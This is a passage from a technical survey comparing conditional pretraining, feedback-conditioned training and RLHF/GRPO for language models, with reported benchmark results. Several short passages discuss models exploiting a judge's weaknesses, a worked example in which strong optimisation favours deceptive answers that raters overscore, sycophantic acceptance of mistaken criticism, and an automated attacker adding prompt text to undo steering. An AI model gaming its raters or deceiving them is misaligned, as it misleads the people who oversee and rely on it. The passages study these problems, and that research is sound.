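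Google used the same idea in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, by adding control tokens for toxicity during pretraining. Korbak and colleagues cite it as a case where labelling only a fraction of the data gave good results. But *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers disclose about their training data, notes that Google gave too little detail about the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method. Google also did not publish the size of the training corpus. PaLM 2 therefore shows that a major developer thought the method worth using at scale, but it gives little evidence of how much the method helped.

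Open models followed in May 2023. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters from LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets. These were existing models trained further on text with descriptive tags and a short synopsis. The post includes examples of the tags making a chatbot helpful or unhelpful, but no measurements.

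### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a label that takes no extra work to produce, the domain name of each document's source. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the document. The model is trained to predict the document but not the domain name. The last 10% of training uses documents without domain names, so the model learns to work without them.

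The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on ten question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, with no address in the prompt:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| No addresses, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of the data | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |

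MeCo performed as well as ordinary pretraining that used 50% more data. Leaving out the final phase lowered performance by 6.4 points, which shows how strongly a model can come to depend on its label. Mixing in some unlabelled text from the start prevented nearly all of this loss. Gao and colleagues also found gains at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though they trained each model only once and trained the largest on half as much data.

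Without the address, a model has to infer the kind of document from the text so far and average its predictions over the possibilities. A model that always receives the address during training gets no practice at this, so it comes to depend on the address. The final phase of training, which omits the address, provides that practice without erasing what the model has learned about addresses.

Users can therefore steer the finished model by starting the prompt with a web address. On questions about everyday knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Text generated after Wikipedia's address was several times less toxic than text generated normally. Invented addresses also worked, such as factquizmaster.com for a quiz.

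### How specific a label should be

Gao and colleagues tested which properties of a web address matter, since an address is not itself a quality score. Replacing every domain with a random string gave the same average as the real domains, 56.7, so the training benefit comes from grouping related documents rather than from the meaning of the name. Using only endings such as "org" gave 56.2, and using full page addresses gave 56.8. Keeping only the most common 0.2% of domains, which cover 42% of the text, gave 56.4, so rare sources contribute too.

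Later experiments found similar results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic categories had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores saved as much training data as URLs did, though using both together did not consistently help. The earlier quality scores seem to have failed because they were too coarse. This would also explain why topics worked for Gao and colleagues, whose labels were short descriptions written for each document, such as "technology leader biography".

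These results concern the speed of learning. For steering, two labels were enough to make Korbak and colleagues' models far less toxic, as long as each label covered a short piece of text. A developer who wants both faster learning and steering may need many different labels, each covering a short piece of text, and these take a lot of compute to produce. Korbak and colleagues expect labelling to take little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model, and Rallio adds that the labels can be reused. However, when Gao and colleagues had a language model write the topics, the labelling took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as many as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

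*Steerable by Design* uses the most fine-grained labels. It argues that a developer who picks a few labels in advance has to restart pretraining to add another, so it uses 844 labels taken from a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. Each stretch of about 256 tokens is labelled with features that are present and others that are absent. The labels enter through a separate network that the text cannot alter. When the user gives no label, the model predicts the features of the next stretch and conditions on that prediction.

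The main model, Mancelle-3B, has about three billion parameters. The researchers steered it towards various concepts and let an automated attacker add text to the prompt to remove those concepts from its output. Mancelle kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. A model of similar size fine-tuned on Mancelle's steered conversations kept 85%, so fine-tuning recovered most of the robustness to this attack. When the attacker could optimise the prompt using the model's gradients, Mancelle kept at least 81%, but the fine-tuned models kept only 33% to 42%.

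Labelling used only 5–10% of the computing budget because the researchers labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them over a run of 500 billion. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing as pretraining. Mancelle scored slightly below the comparison model on a set of general benchmarks (0.317 against 0.338), and the researchers attribute the gap to the repeated data.

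### Tagging only the harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of missing labels by leaving safe text untagged. They insert a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in text that their classifiers flag as unsafe. A prompt without a tag is then normal input, and the user doesn't have to request good behaviour.

Safe Beam Search uses the warning tag during generation. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. The safe version also checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. At every step it discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

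Because tags fill about a twentieth of the positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, a well-trained model gives the tag a probability of roughly 0.05 × P(unsafe | text so far). In effect, the model learns to classify safety as well as to predict text. Conditional training learns the left-hand side of the reweighting formula directly, while Safe Beam Search combines the unlabelled model with an estimate of P(g | s, a). Safe Beam Search does this crudely, because it always discards half the candidates, even when all of them are safe.

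Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a 600-billion-token corpus, and combined the tag with several changes to the data. They rewrote moderately unsafe text to add context and warnings, and turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them again on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests:

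| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Tag and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on all the text. This is more direct evidence against filtering than the GLUE scores, because a model that has never seen harmful text seems to handle harmful requests worse.

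The model answered about 30% of harmful requests when the tag appeared only in instruction fine-tuning, and about 8% when it appeared in pretraining. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has to start early. But the model with the late tag had standard pretraining, while the other model's pretraining data apparently also included the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. In the table, those additions alone halved the rate, so the timing of the tag explains only part of the gap. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%.

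Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more carefully. They used the same model size and data, and began the interventions at the start or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, training only on safe text until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

With Safe Beam Search, starting immediately worked best, presumably because the model had the most practice with the tag. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest both before and after instruction tuning. The best time to introduce labels therefore depends on whether the finished system will use them. The model trained only on safe text was again the least safe before instruction tuning. Starting early did not noticeably harm general ability, as the average benchmark score was 37.2% for an immediate start, 36.7%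 for 20% and 35.6% for 60%.

### Rewriting and judging in place of labels

Researchers at Meta have gone further and given up next-token prediction on the original text. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, appears in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026). It splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens, and an existing, fully trained model helps in two ways:

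1. As a rewriter, it replaces an unsafe continuation with a safe one but leaves the beginning alone. The model in training still sees unsafe text and learns to steer away from it.
2. As a judge, it compares possible continuations, which can include the original, the rewrite and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. The model then learns to make the best more likely and, in the main version, the worst less likely.

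Early in training, the original or rewritten text usually wins. Later, the model's own attempts win more often, and the process becomes reinforcement learning.

Most of the experiments continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Optimising for safety raised its average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, and optimising for factual accuracy raised its factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. In the factuality experiment, the same judge model provided the training rewards and much of the evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

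Tan and colleagues also trained the same architecture from scratch. The safety score was 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 with imitation of the rewrites alone, and 97.5 with the judge and the model's own attempts added, so rewriting supplied nearly all of the safety gain. The judge mattered much more for quality. On ordinary text, the model won 1.3% of comparisons against the original Llama after ordinary pretraining, 1.6% after imitating the rewrites, and 32.4% after the full method. The safety scores need some caution, because the original Llama scored only 76.9 despite writing far better text. Incoherent text can evidently pass as safe, and one of the researchers' test models collapsed into producing harmless strings of meaningless words.

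The baselines were ordinary pretraining and imitation of the rewrites, so the results don't show whether the method beats quality labels. The method needs no label at run time, but it requires generating and judging many continuations during training. Optimising for either safety or factual accuracy did not improve the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both during training, and the user has no label for adjusting the balance later.

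## Conditioning on written feedback and combining it with online training

SteerLM's lists of ratings can distinguish responses that would get the same overall score, but somebody has to choose the attributes in advance. A written comment can describe any feature of a response. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct answer that repeats itself and a concise one full of typing errors. A judge might score both 0.8, but written comments would show how they differ.

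Using comments also avoids the need to convert feedback into scores, which can be awkward. A user's "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare, since answers to easy mathematics problems get praise more readily than answers to hard programming tasks.

Conditioning on a comment puts it in place of the outcome in the reweighting formula, so the model favours responses that were likely to receive that comment. The comment can be rare, because only its relative frequency across responses matters. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers write "Correct and clear" about 2% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. Conditioning on that comment gives a right answer 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 95% of the time. If reviewers write "I'm so happy" about 2% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, conditioning on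 it gives a right answer only 67% of the time.

Most comments occur only once in a log, which would make them useless as labels for a network trained from scratch. A pretrained language model can do better because it already treats sentences with similar meanings similarly. Luo and colleagues also hope that it can combine comments, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. A model trained on answers labelled "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might learn to write an answer that is correct and concise. They do not test this directly.

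### Feedback with fixed wording

Two methods from February 2023 put feedback into words, but the words contained no more information than a rating. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) places a worse and a better answer to the same prompt in one training sequence, each with a label such as "Bad" or "Good". The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels, and at run time the user asks for a good answer. The two answers are often similar, so training hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random to discourage the model from copying the first answer.

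The researchers fine-tuned six-billion-parameter models on human preference data, and 75 people compared the results. On summaries, the raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF in 45.3% of comparisons and RLHF in 30.8%, with the rest tied. They preferred Chain of Hindsight to conditional fine-tuning with a single label in 42.3% of comparisons and the single-label method in 29.6%, so training on both answers together seems to help. Smaller models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

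Chain of Hindsight automatically filled in templates such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary" from the ratings. Raters preferred the version with these phrases in 15.1% of comparisons and a version with only binary labels in 10.6%, and they called the other 74.3% ties. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) This small difference shows the effect of more natural phrasing, but the experiment could not measure the value of a real explanation.

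*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the relabelling trick used for goal-reaching robots to instructions. Its method, hindsight instruction relabelling, samples answers from the model and checks them. If an answer is wrong, it replaces the instruction with one that the answer satisfies. The model then trains on all the relabelled instruction-answer pairs and generates new answers.

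On 12 reasoning tasks, the method's average accuracy was about 68%, compared with 56% for filtering, which repeatedly clones the correct answers, and 35% for PPO. More than half of the lead over filtering came from two tasks that involved tracking shuffled objects. The method also used a loss term to keep the model's answers varied. Without it, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 48.3% on a logic task and from 90.3% to 47.2% on a task about shapes. Filtering scored 86.7% and 66.7% on those tasks, so relabelling alone does not explain the method's advantage.

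### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues used comments that a model wrote separately for each answer. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played the reviewer. The first stage is offline:

1. The base model writes eight responses to each prompt. The program drops prompts where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, then keeps one right and one wrong response for each remaining prompt.
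2. The reviewer writes a short comment on each response, such as "Correct and clear", along with a score from 0 to 10.
3. The model trains to predict the response from the comment and the prompt, using the ordinary cloning loss. Special markers around the comment separate it from the prompt.

The second stage is online:

1. The program picks a favourable comment from a pool and places it before a new prompt. The model writes four responses.
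2. The reviewer comments on each one.
3. The model trains on each response with its *new* comment, and the process repeats.

If the model is prompted with "Correct and clear" but writes a confused answer, the training example pairs that answer with the reviewer's actual criticism. The cycle resembles Quark's repeated sampling and relabelling, with comments in place of reward tokens.

The paper's title is a little misleading, because scores still determine which comments enter the favourable pool, and the first stage selects responses by correctness. The reviewer also sees the reference answer when judging whether the final result is correct. The comments therefore convey an answer checker's verdict, which ordinary user feedback would not do reliably.

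### Results against GRPO

Luo and colleagues compared the method with filtered fine-tuning and with GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each response an advantage based on the rewards R in the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of five responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The successful response gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, limiting the size of each change as PPO does. The group mean replaces the value function that PPO has to learn. In this comparison, the rewards were GPT-5-nano's scores.

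The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Comments, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

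In mathematics, the offline stage added 1.8 points and the online stage another 9.9. GRPO gained almost as much using only scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on fresh responses rather than from the comments. The online stage contributed a smaller share in general reasoning, where the offline stage added 4.8 of the 9.1 points gained.

The result is still notable for supervised learning. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, three rounds of cloning correct answers closed only about 30% of the gap to GRPO, while here the conditioned model closed it completely, but the two experiments differ in their tasks and amount of training. Luo and colleagues did not test repeated filtering, or an online version with only "correct" and "incorrect" as labels, so it is unclear how much the comments add to a simple label.

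In mathematics, changing the training settings affected the average score by more than the method's 0.3-point lead over GRPO. The method averaged 35.3% with a smaller batch of prompts and one update per batch of new responses instead of four. Under those settings, replacing the reviewer's comments with casual ones like an ordinary user's lowered the average to 32.8%. Even rough comments were therefore useful, although the simulated user had also seen the reference answer.

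Late in training, GPT-5-nano, the judge, began to score GRPO's responses higher than the conditioned model's, even though the two had similar accuracy. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conditioning avoids exploiting the judge's weaknesses. But the scores also depended on clarity and completeness, so GRPO's responses may have been better in those respects.

### Asking for praise or criticism

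To check whether the comments really controlled the model, Luo and colleagues varied them on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Requested comment | Accuracy | Responses containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but long-winded | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Criticism | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The base model scored 63.8%, so conditioning on praise raised accuracy by less than five points, while conditioning on criticism lowered it by almost 47. A model can write a wrong answer without being able to work out the correct one, so a large gap between good and bad labels shows that the model uses the label, but not that the good label makes it much more capable.

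The code example also shows that a comment can have unwanted associations. The requested comment described a correct answer, yet the model's accuracy was well below the base model's. Code seems to have been more common in poor responses in these data, so asking for code may also have made the model imitate other features of those responses.

### Why comments about length caused instability

Some of the favourable comments praised responses for being concise. When Luo and colleagues left these comments in the pool for the online stage, responses became shorter over time and the training loss became unstable. They suggest a feedback loop in which the model writes short responses on request, the reviewer calls them concise, and training makes the next ones shorter.

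The reweighting formula explains how this can happen. Each round multiplies the current policy's probability of a response by the chance that the response receives the requested comment. Suppose the reviewer is twice as likely to call a 300-token response concise as a 600-token one. One round doubles the probability of the shorter response relative to the longer one, and five rounds multiply that ratio by 32. Repetition also strengthens correctness, but responses can usually keep getting shorter after they are already correct. Eventually, they are too short for the model to reason through the problem.

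Removing comments about length from the pool solved the problem. Responses then grew steadily longer, as they often do under GRPO.

### Using a comment to revise an answer

A reviewer's most useful remark may be specific, such as "step 3 should divide by 2", but nobody can sensibly request it before the answer exists. Luo and colleagues told the reviewer not to mention where an answer went wrong, so the reviewer's comments resemble a large set of quality labels more than explanations.

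Specific criticism is easier to use as information for a second attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, contrast this with treating feedback as a goal in hindsight. In one of their methods, the model answers a question, receives a comment and writes a revised answer. It then learns to produce good revised answers from the original question alone, so users don't have to supply a comment. On one type of logic puzzle, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy was 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO and 80.2% with this method. On MATH500, the gain over GRPO was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%.

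Song and colleagues also replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. This lowered performance, which is more direct evidence than the earlier experiments that written explanations help. However, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments, and they may have passed some of its ability to the smaller model.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid writing a second answer. They put the feedback into the prompt, ask for a correct solution, and recalculate the probability of each token in the original answer. The token's advantage is

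log [π(token | prompt, feedback, text so far) / π(token | prompt, text so far)]

Guidance amplifies the same kind of ratio, but in this method criticism makes the mistakes it describes less likely, because it refers to an earlier attempt that the model should correct. The same criticism makes those mistakes more likely in a feedback-conditional policy, where the comment describes the answer the user wants.

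On recent competitive programming problems, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The feedback could include error messages and a correct solution from another of the model's attempts. In a shorter run, using both gave 48.3%, compared with 39.9% for error messages alone and 42.6% for solutions alone. The method did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was probably less able to identify its mistakes from the feedback.

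A model that learns to act on criticism may also act on mistaken criticism. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, identifies this risk for methods that keep comments in the model's input during training. It also connects mistaken feedback with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a critic wrongly objects to eight of the correct answers. If the model always gives in, accuracy improves only if the critic corrects more than eight of the 20 wrong answers.

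### Using reward tokens to vary GRPO's attempts

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, all the attempts in a group of five will have the same result 59% of the time. The problem also occurs when a task is so hard that every attempt fails. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses written feedback to learn from failed attempts.

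Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use conditioning to make the attempts more varied. Their method has two stages:

1. The model trains on successful and failed attempts, with a token for high or low reward in the prompt. This is ordinary conditional behaviour cloning.
2. GRPO begins from this model. The program randomly assigns one of the two tokens to each attempt in a group, then calculates advantages from the actual rewards.

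At run time, the user always supplies the high-reward token.

Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time with the high-reward token and 10% of the time with the low-reward token. If the program chooses the tokens with equal probability, all five attempts have the same result only 6% of the time. Zhong and colleagues prove that the average variance of the rewards in a group is at least

((G − 1) / G) · p(1 − p) · d²

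where G is the group size, p is the probability of choosing the high-reward token, and d is the difference between the two tokens' average rewards. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.128.

More variation does not guarantee more useful information, though. If every attempt with the high-reward token succeeds, they can all receive the same positive advantage. Training then favours none of them over the others, and the changes cancel out on average because probabilities must add up to one. Any benefit must come from differences between attempts with the same token, or from what the shared network learns across tokens.

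The researchers tested the method on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model completes tasks by calling software tools over several rounds. An attempt earns 1 if it makes all the required calls and leaves the system in the correct final state, and 0 otherwise. The first stage used up to 800 expert attempts and 800 failures, with a tenth of each held out for testing. The ordinary fine-tuning baseline used only the expert attempts.

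| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Expert attempts only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert attempts only | GRPO with reward tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with reward tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The tokens did not help a model that had never learned what they meant. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which raised Qwen's accuracy by 25 points even when the second stage was ordinary GRPO. Adding the tokens to the second stage gave Qwen another 11.25 points and Llama 2.5. The test set had only 80 tasks, so these last two gains amount to nine more tasks for Qwen and two for Llama.

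The training settings also favoured the full method. Its labelled first stage made five passes over the data, while the expert-only version made two, so the model trained on each expert attempt more often, in addition to training on the failures. The listed batch size was 256 for GRPO with reward tokens and 64 for the GRPO baseline. Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 61.25%, but unlike the other models, it was not fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks.

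Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the reward tokens just made the model more random. With the full method, the randomness of the model's token choices fell by about half during training while rewards rose, so a general increase in randomness does not explain the improvement. The evidence that reward tokens made groups of attempts more varied is weaker. After the same first stage, the average gap between the highest and lowest advantages was 3.58 with reward tokens and 3.46 without them. Both figures exceed 2.5, the largest gap their formula allows for five attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, so the researchers may have measured the gap across more than one group.

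## Conditioning compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Earlier sections compared conditioning with RLHF mainly by test scores. Each method also has an exact target, the distribution of responses that perfect training would produce. Comparing the targets helps separate differences between them from differences in how close training gets to each one.

### Two targets

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, sample pairs of responses from it, and ask people to choose the better response in each pair. They then train a reward model r to predict the choices, assuming that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

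exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Finally, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The symbol β is a temperature again, as in weighted regression, and π₀ now stands for the behaviour policy. For any one prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

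where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Advantage-weighted regression uses the same formula for single actions.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

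The target for conditioning comes from the reweighting formula:

π₊(y) = π₀(y) · P(good | y) / P(good)

Conditioning and RLHF both have targets that multiply the starting probability of a response by a factor that depends on its quality. If the reward is log P(good | y) and β is 1, the two targets are the same. With that reward and any other β, RLHF's target is the same as that of guidance with a power of 1/β.

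In practice the reward is usually something else. Suppose a model gives three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 20%, 50% and 90% of raters approve of them. These are the numbers from the earlier three-action example. If RLHF uses the approval rate itself as the reward, the targets are:

| Target | First | Second | Third | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
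| Conditioning on approval | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLHF, β = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| RLHF, β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

RLHF lets a developer adjust how strongly to favour high-scoring responses, which plain conditioning does not. Another way to get this control is to sample N responses, keep the one with the highest score, and vary N. In the example, the best of four responses has an average approval of 0.60. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that this best-of-N method approaches RLHF's target as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which holds for real models.

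### One policy, two optimisation problems

The conditioned policy is the best policy under a KL penalty and, by Russo's theorem, also the best policy under a χ² cap. Both results hold because the two problems also have different objectives. The KL problem maximises the average of log P(good | y), while the χ² problem maximises the average of P(good | y).

In the example, the conditioned policy has a KL divergence of 0.17 from the starting model. Another policy with the same KL divergence, with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.35 and 0.28, has a slightly higher average approval (0.504 against 0.500). So conditioning does not quite maximise average approval under a KL cap. This is consistent with Russo's theorem, because the other policy has a higher χ² divergence (0.44 against 0.39).

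The targets of conditioning and KL-penalised reinforcement learning also converge when a checker marks each response right or wrong, for example on mathematics problems. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β approaches zero, the RLHF target becomes the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is also the conditioning target. The correct answers keep their relative proportions because they all earn the same reward. If the starting model is right 10% of the time, the RLHF target for β = 0.1 is already right 99.96% of the time.

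### RLHF as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that Bayesian inference explains why RLHF works. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis fits the evidence. In RLHF, the starting model supplies the prior and exp(r/β) measures the fit, where r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the result is the starting model conditioned on being inoffensive. Both reinforcement learning and generating texts then discarding the offensive ones can approximate that distribution.

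On this view, the KL penalty matters more than maximising reward. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent or less varied. They also cite a method that achieved results comparable to RLHF by minimising a divergence in a way that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

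The Bayesian view distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. In this view, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets β, the strength of the penalty, as setting how certain the model should treat the evidence as being, with a very small β treating it as certain. The same work also reports that, at the same distance, an explicit penalty yielded a higher reward model score than stopping training early, but no more of the true reward.

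More recent practice weakens the claim that the penalty is essential. Chaudhry trained with GRPO and no KL penalty, and accuracy still rose by about ten points. Collapse is probably less of a danger there because many different solutions earn the full reward and training stops long before the optimum. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not explain how reward grows during RLHF and that it offers little help with choosing settings.

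### The argument for conditioning

Since the two targets can be the same, the argument for conditioning depends on how developers use each method. Some alignment researchers prefer conditioning for language models because it keeps the model's task close to prediction. The model learns the full variety of highly rated text, which helps someone who wants ten different drafts to choose from, while RLHF with a small β steers the model towards whatever scores best.

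They also argue that a user can ask for a high score that people regularly achieve, which exploits the raters' weaknesses less. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good and score 1, one in 10,000 is deceptive but scores 2, and the rest score 0. Conditioning on a score of at least 1 produces a deceptive answer 0.1% of the time, while the RLHF target with β = 0.1 produces one 96% of the time. But the safety comes from moderate optimisation, which either method can apply. With β = 1, the RLHF target produces a deceptive answer less than 0.1% of the time, and conditioning on a score of 2 produces only deceptive answers.

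The point about variety has better evidence. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), while conditioning minimises KL(π₊ ‖ π), where the policy π is the second argument instead of the first. The difference matters whenever training is imperfect. Suppose the target gives two correct proofs a probability of one half each, and the policy has learned only one of them. RLHF's divergence is then log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.007 of a reward point. The divergence for conditioning is infinite, because the policy gives the other proof zero probability.

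Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write computer-checked proofs in Lean, using a family of divergences that ranges from the one conditioning minimises to the one reinforcement learning minimises. Models trained near the conditioning end proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained near the reinforcement learning end had the highest success rate on a single attempt. The choice therefore depends partly on how many attempts the user can make. A KL penalty can also preserve variety in a model's outputs, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it lowers training accuracy.

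Repeated conditioning reduces the variety of a model's responses too. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model trained repeatedly on its own samples, with the same reward for every response. Under a condition on how the model's randomness depends on its parameters, they prove that it falls on average, because sampling errors accumulate.

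A model that is repeatedly retrained on its own answers can lose variety by chance. Suppose it gives each of two correct answers half the time, and each round it is retrained to match the proportions in a sample of ten of its answers. The sample usually isn't split evenly, and the next round starts from the new split. The chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% at the start to about 17% after ten rounds. A correctness filter can't prevent this, since it keeps both answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated samples, seems to have had a similar loss of variety without any reinforcement learning.

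### The argument against conditioning

The conditioning and RLHF targets both contain π₀(y) as a factor, so neither can give probability to a response that π₀ never produces. Critics object that conditioning cannot go far beyond its data, but strictly this limit applies to both. The methods differ in how much they raise the probability of rare responses. In the three-response example, one round of conditioning raises the best response from 10% to 25%, and RLHF with β = 0.1 raises it to 94%.

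Reinforcement learning also collects new samples from the model as it trains. A solution that the starting model finds once in a thousand attempts may appear once in ten after some training, which provides many more examples to learn from. A dataset sampled only from the starting model mostly covers what that model could already do. In Chaudhry's experiment, about a third of the problems in the mixed training set were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers.

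Most of GRPO's improvement on that set came from hard problems. On the hard test problems, the starting model scored 29%, the models that imitated correct answers scored between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models scored between 41% and 58%. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations for imitation and one for GRPO, so GRPO had no advantage in tuning. Both methods also had the same number of sampled answers on the easy and mixed sets.

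Even so, GRPO mainly made the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 98% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from several model families. Reinforcement learning mostly reranked tokens that the base model already favoured, at a few points in the text where the model was uncertain. A contrastive method that trained only at those points, on the base model's own samples, matched or beat full reinforcement learning on mathematics with far less computation. Samples from the base model can therefore be enough for large gains if training uses them well.

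Conditioning also gives a developer no explicit objective to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a penalty for long answers or expensive tool calls from the reward, and keep training while the total rises. A developer who uses conditioning has to build every such trade-off into the definition of success, and the data determine how far each round of training moves the policy.

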